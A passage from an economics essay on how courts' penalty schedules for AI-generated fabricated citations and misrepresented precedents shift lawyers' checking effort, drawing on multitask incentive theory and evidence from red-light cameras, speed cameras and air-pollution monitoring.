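Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type of error up to mid-December 2025 and that misrepresented precedents were also frequent. Charlotin's database lists a Nevada case from December 2025, *Harvey v. Torrent Leasing*, with one false quotation, one misrepresented case and no fabricated cases. But misrepresentation is not new, since *Mata* already had seven misrepresented cases in 2023.

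Even a complete yearly breakdown would count only the errors courts noticed. Suppose, as in the first section's example, that courts discover half of all fabricated citations and one in twenty misrepresented authorities. In one year, lawyers file 100 fabricated citations and 300 misrepresented authorities, and courts discover 50 and 15 of them, respectively. The next year, lawyers file 20 and 400, and courts discover 10 and 20. Discovered errors fall from 65 to 30, even though the errors in filings rise from 400 to 420.

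Recorded errors can also rise because courts read more carefully. If filings stayed the same but courts found one misrepresented authority in ten instead of one in twenty, the recorded number would double from 15 to 30. Someone looking only at the database would wrongly conclude that lawyers or their AI tools had got worse.

The database's entry rule also favours fabricated citations. A nonexistent case is itself a sign of AI use, but a misread precedent could be an ordinary human mistake, so courts are more likely to attribute a misreading to AI when the same brief cites a fake case. Charlotin generally includes an error only if the court at least implies that AI produced it. Some recorded misrepresentations may have come to light only because a fake case made the judge suspicious. Judges also leave some misrepresentations out of their counts, as the Oregon court did in *Doiban*.

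Recording the cases takes work too. Bloomberg Government quoted Charlotin describing the upkeep of the database as "really starting to feel a bit too much". With less time for each decision, he would probably still record the fake cases, which judges tend to list by name, but he might miss a misstated holding deep in an opinion.

A random sample of filings would give a better answer if someone read every cited case, even in briefs that nobody had complained about. The sample would need to include briefs from before 2023, because lawyers also made mistakes without AI. While testing their agent, Liu and colleagues found more than ten uncorrected human errors in the original appeal briefs. One brief quoted a case as saying "avoiding an abrupt change" when the actual words were "an abrupt and unexpected change".

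## How a penalty schedule divides effort between obvious and subtle errors

A lawyer with an hour to check a brief can spend it looking up citations or reading the cases. Adding a second type of error to the earlier model shows how a penalty schedule affects this choice. Let the subscript 1 stand for fabricated citations and 2 for misrepresented authority. The lawyer spends t₁ minutes on lookups and t₂ minutes on reading, and tries to keep this total as low as possible:

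**c(t₁, t₂) + m₁ × (L₁ + d₁ × F₁) + m₂ × (L₂ + d₂ × F₂)**

Here *c* is the cost of the lawyer's time, *m* is the average number of errors of each type that the lawyer misses, and *d* and *F* are again the detection probability and the fine. *L* is what the lawyer loses from a missed error even without a fine, for example because the argument fails or the client leaves. If *L*₂ were zero, a lawyer who faced no fine for misrepresented authority would never read a case, so a fine for fabricated citations could not reduce the time spent reading.

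Suppose that an AI draft contains, on average, one fabricated citation and one misrepresented authority, and that missing either costs the lawyer $500 even without a fine. Ten minutes of lookups catch 63% of the fabricated citations, while catching the same share of misrepresented authorities takes 40 minutes of reading. The shares missed after t₁ minutes of lookups and t₂ minutes of reading are m₁ = e^(−t₁/10) and m₂ = e^(−t₂/40), so each further minute catches less. Courts find 80% of the fabricated citations that reach them and 10% of the misrepresented authorities. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often judges notice either error.

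### When the lawyer has a fixed hour

With no fines, the lawyer does best by spending 23 minutes on lookups and 37 on reading. At that point, one more minute is worth about $5 on either task. Over 100 such briefs, the lawyer misses 10 fabricated citations and 40 misrepresented authorities.

The court now fines the lawyer $500 for each fabricated citation and nothing for misrepresented authority. The expected fine for a missed fabrication is $400, which raises the lawyer's total expected cost of missing one to $900. The lawyer moves about five minutes from reading to lookups. Missed fabrications fall from 10 to 6, but missed misrepresentations rise from 40 to 45, so the total rises from 50 to 51. The court would notice only about 9 of these errors, down from 12, and might well conclude that the fine had worked.

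A $500 fine displaces little reading time, but a larger fine displaces more. At $5,000 per fabricated citation, the lawyer would spend only 19 minutes reading and would miss 62 misrepresented authorities, for a total of 63 errors. A lawyer who fears a large fee award or a dismissal on top of a $500 fine may behave as if the fine were that high.

Limited time can also stop people from checking at all. When Huang and colleagues added a limit on time or attention to their model of delegation, some workers who would otherwise have done the task themselves handed it to AI and accepted the result unchecked. They didn't have time to do the work by hand and weren't good enough at checking to make it worthwhile.

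Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the general theory behind this kind of displacement. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The argument goes as follows:

1. The school wants teachers to teach basic skills and to encourage curiosity, but tests measure only the basic skills.
2. Teachers do some of both without any bonus, because people do not dislike every hour of work.
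3. A bonus for test scores makes an hour spent on basic skills more rewarding, while an hour spent on curiosity earns what it did before.
4. If the two compete for the teacher's time, the teacher moves hours towards basic skills. If the hours are fully interchangeable, a teacher who responds only to pay stops encouraging curiosity altogether.

They also derived how strong the incentive for the measured task should be. Leaving aside an adjustment for risk, which makes it weaker but does not change its sign, the best rate is:

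**B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)**

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The fraction C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an hour of lookups is worth 1, an hour of reading is worth 3, and each extra hour of lookups displaces half an hour of reading. The best rate is then 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so any reward for lookups does more harm than good. If lookups don't displace reading, the fraction is zero and the best rate is B₁. If lookups make reading easier, the fraction is negative and the rate should be higher than B₁.

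In one version of the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage with no incentives is best. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. The job is worthless without that attention, so a bonus for speed would ruin it. This extreme result does not apply well to courts, because judges do catch some misrepresented authority, and fake cases waste people's time even in a brief whose other citations are sound. But it shows that a court could do worse by setting a penalty for one type of error than by setting no penalties.

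Their remedy was to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. In a law firm, a paralegal could look up the citations while the lawyer reads the cases.

### When the checks do not compete

A fine for fabricated citations no longer takes time away from reading if someone else does the lookups or the lawyer can work longer. At $300 an hour, the lawyer in the example would choose to spend almost exactly an hour even without a time limit. Adding a $500 fine for fabricated citations increases lookups by six minutes and leaves the 37 minutes of reading unchanged. Missed fabrications fall from 10 to 6, while missed misrepresentations stay at 40.

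A lawyer filing tonight has a nearly fixed amount of time for checking, while a firm with a month to prepare a brief can usually find more. The same penalty schedule could therefore take time away from reading for the lawyer but not for the firm.

A fine for an obvious error can even increase reading when checking for obvious and subtle errors both require opening the case. Suppose opening the case to verify a quotation takes a lawyer four minutes per citation and costs $20, and reading the surrounding passage takes another two minutes and costs $10. Each citation has a 5% chance of containing a false quotation and a 5% chance of misstating the case, and either error would cost this lawyer $250. Avoiding each error is therefore worth $12.50 per citation, or $25 for both. Opening the case and reading the passage costs $30, so the lawyer does neither.

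If Oregon's $1,000 charge for false quotations also applies, and courts find 40% of them, the charge adds $20 per citation to the value of checking the quotation. The total is then $32.50, which makes opening the case worthwhile. Once the case is open, reading the passage costs another $10 and avoids a $12.50 loss, so the charge for false quotations also leads the lawyer to check for misrepresented authority.

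In *Ringo*, Lagesen required the lawyer to certify having read every cited case, which connects the two checks more directly. A lawyer who has actually read a case knows that it exists and has probably noticed if it is about something else.

Software can again separate checking that a case exists from reading it. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, its tool can look up every citation in a block of text at once, so a lawyer no longer needs to open a case to learn whether it exists. In the fixed-hour example, a tool that cut lookups to two minutes would leave 58 minutes for reading, and the lawyer would miss 23 misrepresented authorities instead of 45. But a lawyer who could stop early would still read for 37 minutes and miss 40. Lawyers who used to open each case mainly to confirm that it existed might stop reading cases.

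A schedule that also penalizes false quotations is less prone to this problem, because a tool that only confirms that a case exists cannot verify the quoted words. Once software can search the full text for a quotation, checkers will lose that reason to open the case too.

The tools' labels may also discourage lawyers from reading the cases. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a test in which the tool marked the citations it found as valid, in green, with a note that it had verified them in CourtListener. It would presumably give the same mark to a real case cited for a point it does not support. The tool caught the invented citations but also rejected several real ones, some because they had only a Westlaw number and others because the brief abbreviated a party's name. Resolving these false alarms takes time that the lawyer could have spent reading.

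### What each fine should be

If a penalty schedule distorts effort because it prices one error and not the other, the obvious remedy is to price both. Economists have a standard benchmark for the amounts. In *law, public enforcement of* (2008), Polinsky and Shavell give the best fine as the harm divided by the probability of detection, a formula they trace back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century:

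**F = h ÷ d**

Here *h* is the harm a missed error does to other people. The lawyer minimizes the cost of checking plus L + d × F for each missed error. Society's total cost is the cost of checking plus L + h for each missed error. If d × F equals h for both types of error, the two totals are the same, so a lawyer who minimizes private costs also minimizes society's. This is true whether doing more of one kind of checking makes the other kind harder, easier or neither, so a court that set both fines correctly would not need to know how lawyers organize their work.

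Oregon's fines are $500 for a fabricated citation and $1,000 for a misrepresented authority. With detection rates of 80% and 10%, the expected fines are $400 and $100. Oregon's fines match the benchmark only if a misrepresented authority does a quarter as much harm as a fabricated citation. If the two do equal harm, the fine for a misrepresented authority should be $4,000, eight times the $500 fine for a fabricated citation.

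An error that does the same harm as another but is half as likely to be found should carry twice the fine. False quotations, which a judge can confirm with a word search, may roughly fit that description. But Oregon's $1,000 rate covers both false quotations and misstatements of law, and a single rate cannot suit both if judges find one much more often than the other.

The harms are probably not equal either. A fabricated citation mostly wastes the time that the opponent and the court spend searching for it. A misrepresented authority that nobody notices could lead a judge to decide the case wrongly, which would justify a ratio higher than eight. The ratio also has no effect when a court does not count misrepresented cases, as in *Doiban*.

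The table shows how many errors of each type the lawyer in the example would miss per 100 briefs under different fines.

| Fine for a fabricated citation | Fine for a misrepresented authority | Missed with a fixed hour | Missed if the lawyer can add time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 fabricated, 40 misrepresented | 10 fabricated, 40 misrepresented |
| $500 | None | 6 fabricated, 45 misrepresented | 6 fabricated, 40 misrepresented |
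| $500 | $1,000 | 7 fabricated, 43 misrepresented | 6 fabricated, 33 misrepresented |
| $500 | $4,000 | 10 fabricated, 40 misrepresented | 6 fabricated, 22 misrepresented |

If the lawyer has a fixed hour, fines can only move minutes from one task to the other. The lawyer in the example already loses the same amount from either error, so the split without fines was the best available, and the $4,000 fine only restores it. The higher fine does much more when the lawyer can add time. Reading rises from 37 minutes with no fines to 60, and missed misrepresentations fall to 22. Under these assumptions, Oregon's low rate for misstatements does more harm by failing to prompt extra reading than by shifting time away from reading.

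### What the benchmark leaves out

The formula assumes that the detection probability is fixed and enforcement is free. Polinsky and Shavell add the public cost of imposing the fine, *k*, which gives F = h ÷ d + k. If each error does $400 of harm, confirming a fake case costs the court $100, and ruling on a misrepresented one costs $600, the fines become $600 and $4,600. A court can also raise the detection probability by reading more carefully. If judges found 40% of misrepresented authorities, the fine for each would fall to $1,000 before adding *k*, but the extra reading might cost more than the harm it prevents. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best policy usually accepts some under-deterrence to save on enforcement.

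Mistaken findings are a more serious problem for subtle errors, since competent lawyers can disagree about what a case supports. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, punishing the innocent weakens deterrence just as excusing the guilty does, because it narrows the difference between what careful and careless people can expect to pay. Suppose that a court closely examines one citation in ten, wrongly excuses 20% of the misrepresentations it examines, and wrongly punishes 2% of the accurate citations it examines. These mistakes reduce the incentive to be accurate by 22%. At $4,000 per error, a lawyer who files a brief with 20 accurate citations would also face an expected $160 in undeserved fines, compared with $40 at Oregon's rate.

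A brief with ten misrepresented cases would draw a $40,000 fine at the higher rate, more than many solo lawyers could afford, let alone people representing themselves. Even lawyers who could pay may dislike the risk of a rare and very large fine. Both are reasons to set the fine below the benchmark.

An alternative is to punish the failure to check, whether or not it led to an error. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it only if the tank leaks. The fine for the substandard tank can be smaller, because it only has to match the average harm from such tanks. Courts have begun to regulate checking itself. Henderson (2026) reported in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that a federal appeals court now requires human review of every filing that uses AI. But checking is harder to observe than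 the condition of a tank, because a court usually can't see whether anyone read the cases.

### Does it help to keep lawyers guessing?

If lawyers neglect whatever the schedule leaves out, a court might do better by not telling them what it will punish. Bentham similarly argued in 1830 that civil service candidates who could not predict which part of a subject the examiners would test would have to study all of it.

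In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compared a school deciding whether to announce what will be on a test with police deciding whether to reveal where they are watching for speeding drivers. He found that the better choice depends on how hard it is for people to do what the authority wants. Students who find learning hard need concentrated incentives, so the school should tell them exactly what the test requires. A vaguer standard works better for more able students.

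Suppose a judge has time to read two of the 20 cases cited in a lawyer's brief, 5% of unread citations are wrong, and the fine is $4,000 per error. If the judge does not reveal which two cases she will read, the lawyer faces an expected fine of $20 for each case left unread. A specialist who can check a case in $15 worth of time will read all 20, while a generalist who needs $30 worth will read none. If the judge announced the two cases in advance, the expected fine for leaving either unread would rise to $200, and the generalist would read those two.

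Reading a case is especially difficult or expensive for people without legal training or a paid database. Lazear's result suggests giving them exact instructions, as the Oregon Court of Appeals does in its public notice. In this example, though, the penalty is fixed and only the choice of cases to inspect is secret. A court could therefore publish its fines without telling lawyers which cases it will read.

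In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer studied uncertainty about the rewards themselves. In their model, a worker has two tasks and privately knows which one takes less effort, while the employer wants a balance of both. They proved that if pay is a simple sum of measured results and the worker knows the rates in advance, the employer cannot get every type of worker to put effort into both tasks, even by offering a menu of contracts. The employer can do better by randomly choosing which task will count for more and not revealing the choice until the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk then works on both as insurance.

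An earlier version, *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2014), also analysed an employer who chooses between the two pay formulas after seeing the results, which is closer to what a judge does. This gives the worker a further reason to balance effort, because the more the worker concentrates on one task, the less likely the employer is to choose the formula that rewards that task more. Choosing this way also exposes the worker to less risk than choosing at random.

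But the employer in that model gains by paying less, and a judge has no such stake in the size of a fine. A judge would have to deliberately look for lawyers who hadn't read the cases and punish them for it. In practice, lawyers are mostly uncertain about how large a sanction will be, which depends heavily on candour and repetition. That uncertainty adds risk without giving them much more reason to read the cases, although *Farris* shows that judges do sometimes punish misreadings severely.

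Courts also know which task is easier, since everyone knows that looking up a citation is easier than reading a case. In the model, secrecy is useful when the employer lacks this knowledge. Ederer and colleagues showed that when the employer has it, some transparent scheme always does better than an opaque one, because the employer can pay more for the harder task. If judges could detect both errors reliably, a published schedule with a higher fine for misrepresented authority would be better than an opaque one.

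Vague rules can also deter useful work. Polinsky and Shavell note that people who might wrongly be found at fault tend to take excessive precautions. Lawyers who are unsure whether a judge will call a debatable reading a misrepresentation may protect themselves but hurt their clients by dropping good arguments or turning away people whose cases are affordable only with AI.

Ederer and colleagues assume the employer can measure both tasks. Changing the weights at random does not help if one result cannot be observed, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers do work that no test captures. Judges face the same limit. A judge with discretion can impose a larger fine for a misrepresented authority than any schedule would, but only after noticing the error. If a judge would fine a lawyer $5,000 for each misrepresented authority but notices only one in 50, the expected penalty is $100 per error, the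 same as under Oregon's $1,000 charge when courts find one in ten.

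## Evidence of displaced effort from traffic and pollution enforcement

Nobody has measured how lawyers divide their checking time, but researchers can compare records on drivers and factories when enforcement changes. Some of those records show harm shifting from one form to another, and others show it falling without such a shift.

Three features of enforcement can displace effort, and each can exist without the others. With a *fixed price*, people know what an offence costs and can choose a cheaper version of it. With *predictable detection*, they know where or when the enforcer will look and can comply only there. With a *narrow offence*, the rule covers only one form of a harm, so people can switch to another. A court that charges a published sum for fabricated citations and nothing for misrepresented authority combines all three, because lawyers also know that fake cases are the easiest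 error for a court to find. Displacement in that court would not show that the fixed price caused it.

### Red-light cameras in Houston

Houston installed red-light cameras at 66 intersections in 2006 and 2007 and issued about 800,000 tickets at $75 each. In November 2010, residents voted 53% to 47% to ban the cameras, and the city switched them off immediately. *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) used the vote to estimate the cameras' effect on crashes.

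Studying what happens when cameras are removed avoids a problem with studying their installation, because cities tend to put cameras where crashes have recently peaked, and crashes usually fall after a peak anyway. San Antonio never had a camera programme, yet crashes at the 66 intersections that were its most dangerous in 2003 fell by about half by 2010, much as they did at Houston's camera intersections.

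Gallagher and Fisher used police records from 2003 to 2014 to compare the camera intersections with similar Houston intersections that never had cameras. After the city switched the cameras off, angle crashes, which mostly involve cars on crossing roads, rose by 26%. All other crashes fell by 18% (19% in the published version, as summarized by Morel (2020) in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*). At an intersection with 32 angle crashes and 68 others, roughly the usual mix in Houston, that would mean about 8 more angle crashes and 12 fewer others. Total crashes fell by an estimated 3%, which was not statistically significant.

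A driver who sees the light turn yellow can keep going and risk a ticket, or brake hard and risk being hit from behind. A red-light camera raises the expected fine for continuing but adds no penalty for braking dangerously. Some drivers will therefore accept a higher risk of a crash to avoid the fine, even if they judge both risks correctly. Most red-light running happens just after the light changes, before the cross traffic moves. Many of the tickets were therefore for acts with little risk of a collision.

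The size of this trade-off is uncertain. When Gallagher and Fisher used camera intersections in Dallas as the comparison, angle crashes hardly changed after the removal, while other crashes fell by 28%. When they selected the Houston intersections by their crash records from before the programme, angle crashes rose by 10% and other crashes fell by 9%, but neither change was statistically significant. Their injury estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit large enough to justify the cameras. Morel reports that Gallagher still thinks cameras could work at intersections where angle crashes are frequent year after year.

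The cameras raised the chance of a ticket from very low to almost certain, but the fine stayed at $75, so the results cannot show whether the fixed fine mattered. Drivers knew where the cameras were, but the type of crash changed at the same intersections, so avoiding the cameras cannot be the main explanation. The Houston results most clearly identify the effect of defining the offence narrowly, since the cameras caught drivers who ran the light but not those who stopped dangerously.

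### Pollution moved from air to water

Factories regulated for air pollution can similarly shift their pollution into water. Under the US Clean Air Act, if any air monitor in a county exceeds the federal limit, the state must bring pollution down. *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson, 2019) compared plants regulated under this rule with unregulated plants, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of what plants release into air, water and land. Regulated plants increased their water emissions by 105% and their ratio of water to air emissions by 177%.

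Wet scrubbers are one way this happens. They spray water and chemicals into exhaust gases to remove pollutants, which leaves the plant with dirty liquid. Gibson mentions a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and dumped the waste into the Allegheny River.

Companies also moved pollution between sites. Regulating an average plant raised air emissions at the same company's unregulated plants by 11%. In an earlier version of the study, Gibson (2016) estimated that this increase was 13% and cancelled 57% of the emissions reductions at regulated companies.

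Three earlier studies had found no sign that the Clean Air Act shifted pollution from the air to other media. Gibson's explanation is that regulators concentrate on plants near the offending monitor, so a study that averages all the plants in a county dilutes the effect. A more serious doubt is how much harm the shift did, since the doubled water emissions may have started from a low base and Gibson did not work out whether the public ended up better or worse off.

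*From Air to Water*, by Xiang, Fan and Yu, found a smaller shift in the same direction after China introduced a policy on air pollution in selected cities in 2001. Regulated firms cut sulphur dioxide by 15.9%, but their chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, rose by 11.0%. Firms could reduce this side effect by changing the production process itself.

State officials negotiated a permit with each American plant and considered its costs rather than imposing a flat penalty, yet pollution still moved to the water. A narrow rule can therefore displace harm even when officials consider each plant individually.

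### Speed cameras and the road beyond them

Fixed speed cameras are a good test of predictable detection because drivers can learn where they are, while the speed limit and fines are the same as on the rest of the road. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues studied motorway cameras at two locations and found a V-shaped speed pattern at both, with drivers braking abruptly before the camera and accelerating after it. *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior*, which followed 13 drivers in Curitiba, Brazil, found the same pattern, called a "kangaroo jump", over 116 trips, although speeds around the cameras fell by only 0.69 km/h on average.

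Speed cameras displace harm if drivers go faster than usual after passing them, perhaps to make up lost time, or cause crashes by braking. A V-shaped pattern, in which drivers slow down for the camera and then return to their usual speed, is not enough to show displacement, because their driving elsewhere is unchanged. De Pauw and colleagues found that speeds before and beyond the cameras hardly fell, if at all, which limits what a camera can achieve but does not mean that it made the rest of the road worse.

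Tang (2017), in *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?*, studied crashes near more than 2,500 fixed cameras in Great Britain, comparing sites that already had a camera with sites that would get one later. Within 500 metres of a new camera, collisions fell by 17% to 39% and deaths by 58% to 68%, depending on the method. Tang reports only suggestive evidence that collisions, injuries and deaths rose beyond 1.5 kilometres, which could mean that drivers sped up once out of range.

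By Tang's estimate, another 1,000 cameras would prevent about 1,130 collisions and save 190 lives a year. These figures cover only the kilometre of road around each camera, so the net benefit would be smaller if the cameras caused extra crashes farther away. The figures may also be too high because British guidelines generally required at least four fatal or serious collisions per kilometre in the three years before installation, and some of the later decline would probably have happened without a camera. Gallagher and Fisher studied a camera removal to avoid this problem. Still, the fall in deaths near the cameras is much larger than any benefit from Houston's red-light cameras.

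Speed cameras on a Helsinki ring road also slowed drivers at places without cameras. *Adaptation of Road Users to Fixed-Location Speed Enforcement Cameras* (Kriuchkov, 2025) found that speeds fell by about 10 km/h at the cameras and by about 5 km/h at most of the points without one. Eight years later, drivers were still about 5 km/h slower at the cameras, but at some nearby points they had returned to their old speeds.

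A Finnish study of Helsinki's ordinary streets, *Automaattisen liikennevalvonnan nopeusvaikutukset*, also used control sites and found an effect beyond the area immediately near the cameras. The share of drivers exceeding the limit by more than 10 km/h fell from 12% in autumn 2019 to 5% in autumn 2022. Drivers may not remember exactly where each camera is, or may find it easier to hold a steady speed than to brake repeatedly.

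Recent American results are encouraging but less useful for detecting displacement. Speeding fell 79% at San Francisco's first 33 camera locations after a year, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (2026). The city measured speeds at those locations, so the figure does not show what drivers did between them. In New York, *Assessing the impact of fixed speed cameras on speeding behavior and crashes* (2025) found that the speed camera programme had largely succeeded in reducing speeding and crashes, though its effects over time varied by site.

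### Monitored and unmonitored days

The timing of detection can also be predictable. Many American air monitors sample particle pollution only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution around 1,193 monitoring sites on the other five days.

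Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it almost vanished when the air had recently been clean. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap closed after a monitor was shut down. Few other causes could produce a six-day cycle that appears and disappears in this way.

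Local governments seem to have contributed. They sometimes issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to start a warning on a monitored day.

Zou compared retiring monitors with others in the same state and found that, after retirement, pollution rose on the formerly monitored days but changed little on other days. People had apparently made an extra effort to cut pollution on monitored days without polluting more on the rest. A 1.6% cut on one day in six lowers average pollution by less than 0.3%, but the monitor records the full 1.6%, so the county looks cleaner than it is.

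The satellite is an imperfect check on the monitors. It passes once each morning, measures particles through the whole column of air rather than just the air people breathe, and cannot show which factories or drivers cut back. But these limitations don't explain why the difference would follow the monitoring calendar.

More frequent sampling appears to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year with sampling every sixth day and $41,000 with daily sampling.

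Monitoring pollution on more days does not help if someone can switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 American monitors shut down when bad air was expected, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

### The steps in Germany's speeding fines

Germany's speeding fines give the most direct evidence on a fixed price. The fines rise in steps, so a small difference in speed can mean a much larger penalty. Before February 2009, the fine for driving 20 km/h over the limit outside towns was €30. At 21 km/h over, it was €63.50, and the driver also received a penalty point. Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017), in *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, analysed nearly 155,000 tickets from stretches of motorway with a limit of 100 km/h. The police used mobile cameras, which they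 set up for a few hours at a time, so drivers could predict the fine much better than they could predict where the cameras would be.

If drivers ignored the steps, the number of tickets would change smoothly with speed. There were 36% more drivers than expected at or just below the step at 25 km/h over the limit, and 42% more at or just below the step at 30. Traxler and colleagues found no clusters at the steps from 40 km/h over the limit upwards. Drivers going that fast may care more about speed, or doubt that anyone will catch them.

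In February 2009, the government raised the fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit, bringing the fine for 21 km/h over to €93.50. The share of all measured cars going more than 20 km/h over fell from 3.0% to 2.3%, and more tickets were for speeds at or just below 20 km/h over. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have slowed drivers down, but it fits the idea that some drivers slowed just enough to get a lower fine.

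That shift was good for safety because the offence with the lighter penalty was also less dangerous. Displacement does harm when the more harmful conduct carries the lighter penalty, as may happen when a court fines only fabricated citations.

In a 2013 survey of about 1,000 people with driving licences, most of those asked about a given step in the fine schedule knew roughly where it was. But more than four years after the fines had increased, their guesses about the amounts were still closer to the old fines than to the new ones. People can therefore learn where the steps in a simple schedule are without keeping up with the amounts. Traxler and colleagues estimated that a smooth schedule, with fines closely matched to harm, would be an improvement only if it caused no more than 12% of drivers to stop paying attention to the fines.

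Finland doubled its fixed traffic fines in September 2015, and speeding on main roads fell by about 9%, according to the University of Helsinki's *Speeding decreased after fixed fines were increased*. The share of cars that speed cameras photographed fell by almost a third. At measuring stations where the police did not use cameras, the share of cars more than 10 km/h over the limit also fell, from 12.2% to 11.1%. The higher fines therefore had more effect where detection was likely, as Becker's formula predicts, and there is no sign that they pushed speeding onto unwatched roads. However, other causes are hard to rule out because the fines rose for everyone at once.

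The size of the fine may matter much less to drivers already caught speeding. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, followed more than a million cars past speed cameras for several years. Receiving a ticket cut a driver's rate of speeding by a third and repeat offences by 70%, while a higher fine had little further effect. Drivers seem to have learned mainly that the cameras were working.

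### What carries over to checking AI output

The traffic and pollution evidence gives more reason to worry about which errors a flat penalty covers than about its fixed amount. Higher fixed fines in Germany and Finland were associated with less speeding, while the clearest shifts from one harm to another came from narrow rules. A judge who chooses each sanction individually but punishes only fabricated citations could therefore draw as much effort away from reading as a penalty schedule would.

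Drivers usually know when they are speeding and can avoid a fine by slowing down, but lawyers who file a fake case usually don't know it is fake. They may have to check 20 citations to find one error, or none. A fine can change only how much they search, so they may respond less to a higher fine than drivers do. They also can't aim for the error with the lowest fine, as some German drivers aimed for the speed just below a step in the penalty. But they know which checks they have skipped, so they can still choose to look up every citation and leave the cases unread.

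The link between the two harms is also weaker in citation checking. In Houston, braking hard to avoid a ticket could itself cause a crash, and a scrubber that cleans the air produces dirty water. Looking up one citation does not make another wrong, even if it leaves less time for reading.

A closer parallel can arise when a lawyer corrects an error. An hour before the deadline, a lawyer might discover a fake case and replace it with a real one that the AI suggests, without reading it. If the new case does not support the sentence, the lawyer has replaced a fabricated citation with a misrepresented authority, which the court is less likely to notice. Like the Chinese firms that changed their production process, the lawyer could work differently and read the cases before drafting, which would leave fewer fakes to replace.

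Lawyers also get less feedback than drivers. A speed camera can catch the same driver several times in a year, but a lawyer may misstate cases for years before a judge notices. If that lawyer looks up every citation and never hears a complaint, they will conclude that looking up citations is enough.

The result is also harder to measure. At Dallas's camera intersections, the number of tickets fell by about 66% between the first year and the second, which on its own would suggest a large improvement in safety. Gallagher and Fisher did not have to rely on ticket counts in Houston because the police recorded crashes of every type, whether or not anyone had run a red light. Counts of court sanctions are more like ticket counts. The equivalent of the crash records would be a random sample of fully checked briefs.

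## What happens when enforcers gain or lose discretion

A judge who sets each sanction individually can consider facts that a fixed penalty schedule leaves out, but can also be biased, inconsistent or too lenient. The variation in AI sanctions does not show whether judges are responding to relevant facts or making these mistakes, because nobody knows what the right sanction was in each case. Economists have learned more by studying enforcers who handle thousands of similar cases: water regulators in California, pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat and highway patrol officers in Florida.

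An enforcer can have discretion over where to look for violations, whether to punish them and how much to charge. A fixed penalty removes only discretion over the amount. The evidence differs for each of the three decisions.

### California's $3,000 minimum

Plants that discharge wastewater into California's rivers, lakes or coastal waters need a permit that limits each pollutant. They test their own discharges and report the results to one of nine regional water boards, which can fine them. Since 2000, state law has required the boards to charge at least $3,000 for each of certain violations. The State Water Resources Control Board's *2024 Enforcement Policy* (2024) lists them:

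- **Serious discharges:** the plant exceeds its limit by at least 40% for one group of pollutants, which includes suspended solids, or by at least 20% for another, which includes copper and cyanide.
- **Missing reports:** the plant fails to file certain monitoring reports. The penalty applies again for every full 30 days that a report is late.
- **Repeated smaller violations:** the plant commits four or more within 180 days. The first three are free of the minimum.

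A plant with a copper limit of 10 units therefore owes at least $3,000 if it releases 12. If it releases 11.9, the minimum applies only if the plant has had three violations in the previous 180 days. Plants have defences for events such as natural disasters, and a small, poor community can spend the money on fixing its plant instead. Otherwise the boards may charge more than the minimum but not less.

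To set a discretionary fine, staff score the potential harm from 0 to 10. A table converts that score and the extent of the violation into a share of the legal maximum. Staff then multiply the result by 0.75 to 1.5 each for culpability and cooperation, and by 1.1 or more if the plant has a recent record of violations.

Suppose the maximum is $10,000 a day. A one-day violation with a harm score of 5 and a moderate departure from the permit starts at $1,000. If the plant was grossly negligent (1.5), had a recent violation (1.1) and cooperated exceptionally well (0.75), the fine comes to $1,237.50, which the board must raise to $3,000 if the minimum applies. With a harm score of 8 and a major departure, the same plant would pay $7,425. The fine should also be at least 10% more than the plant gained from the violation, and the board must explain how it reached the total. Judge Castel gave no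 comparable calculation for his $5,000 fine in *Mata*.

In practice, the boards have rarely gone above the minimum. The State Water Resources Control Board's *Report of the Statewide Initiative on Mandatory Minimum Penalty Enforcement* (2009) describes a campaign to clear a backlog of unpunished violations. The organizers expected staff to seek a larger, discretionary penalty from up to 10% of the facilities, but staff thought fewer than 1% deserved one. Kang and Silveira found in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (2021) that when sewage plants paid for violations subject to the minimum, they paid an average of $3,280 for violations from 2000 to 2002 and $3,211 for those from 2006 to 2011.

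The boards also often charged nothing. Of 18,442 recorded violations subject to the minimum between 2000 and 2007, 43% had not led to a penalty of $3,000 or more. Among regional offices with more than 100 such violations, the share ranged from 18% to 58%. When staff checked the database, they found that more than 5,000 unpunished violations were missing from it and 311 exemptions appeared to have no legal basis. Although the legislature had set the minimum penalty, overworked staff still decided, in effect, which plants would pay it.

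### The time a fixed penalty takes

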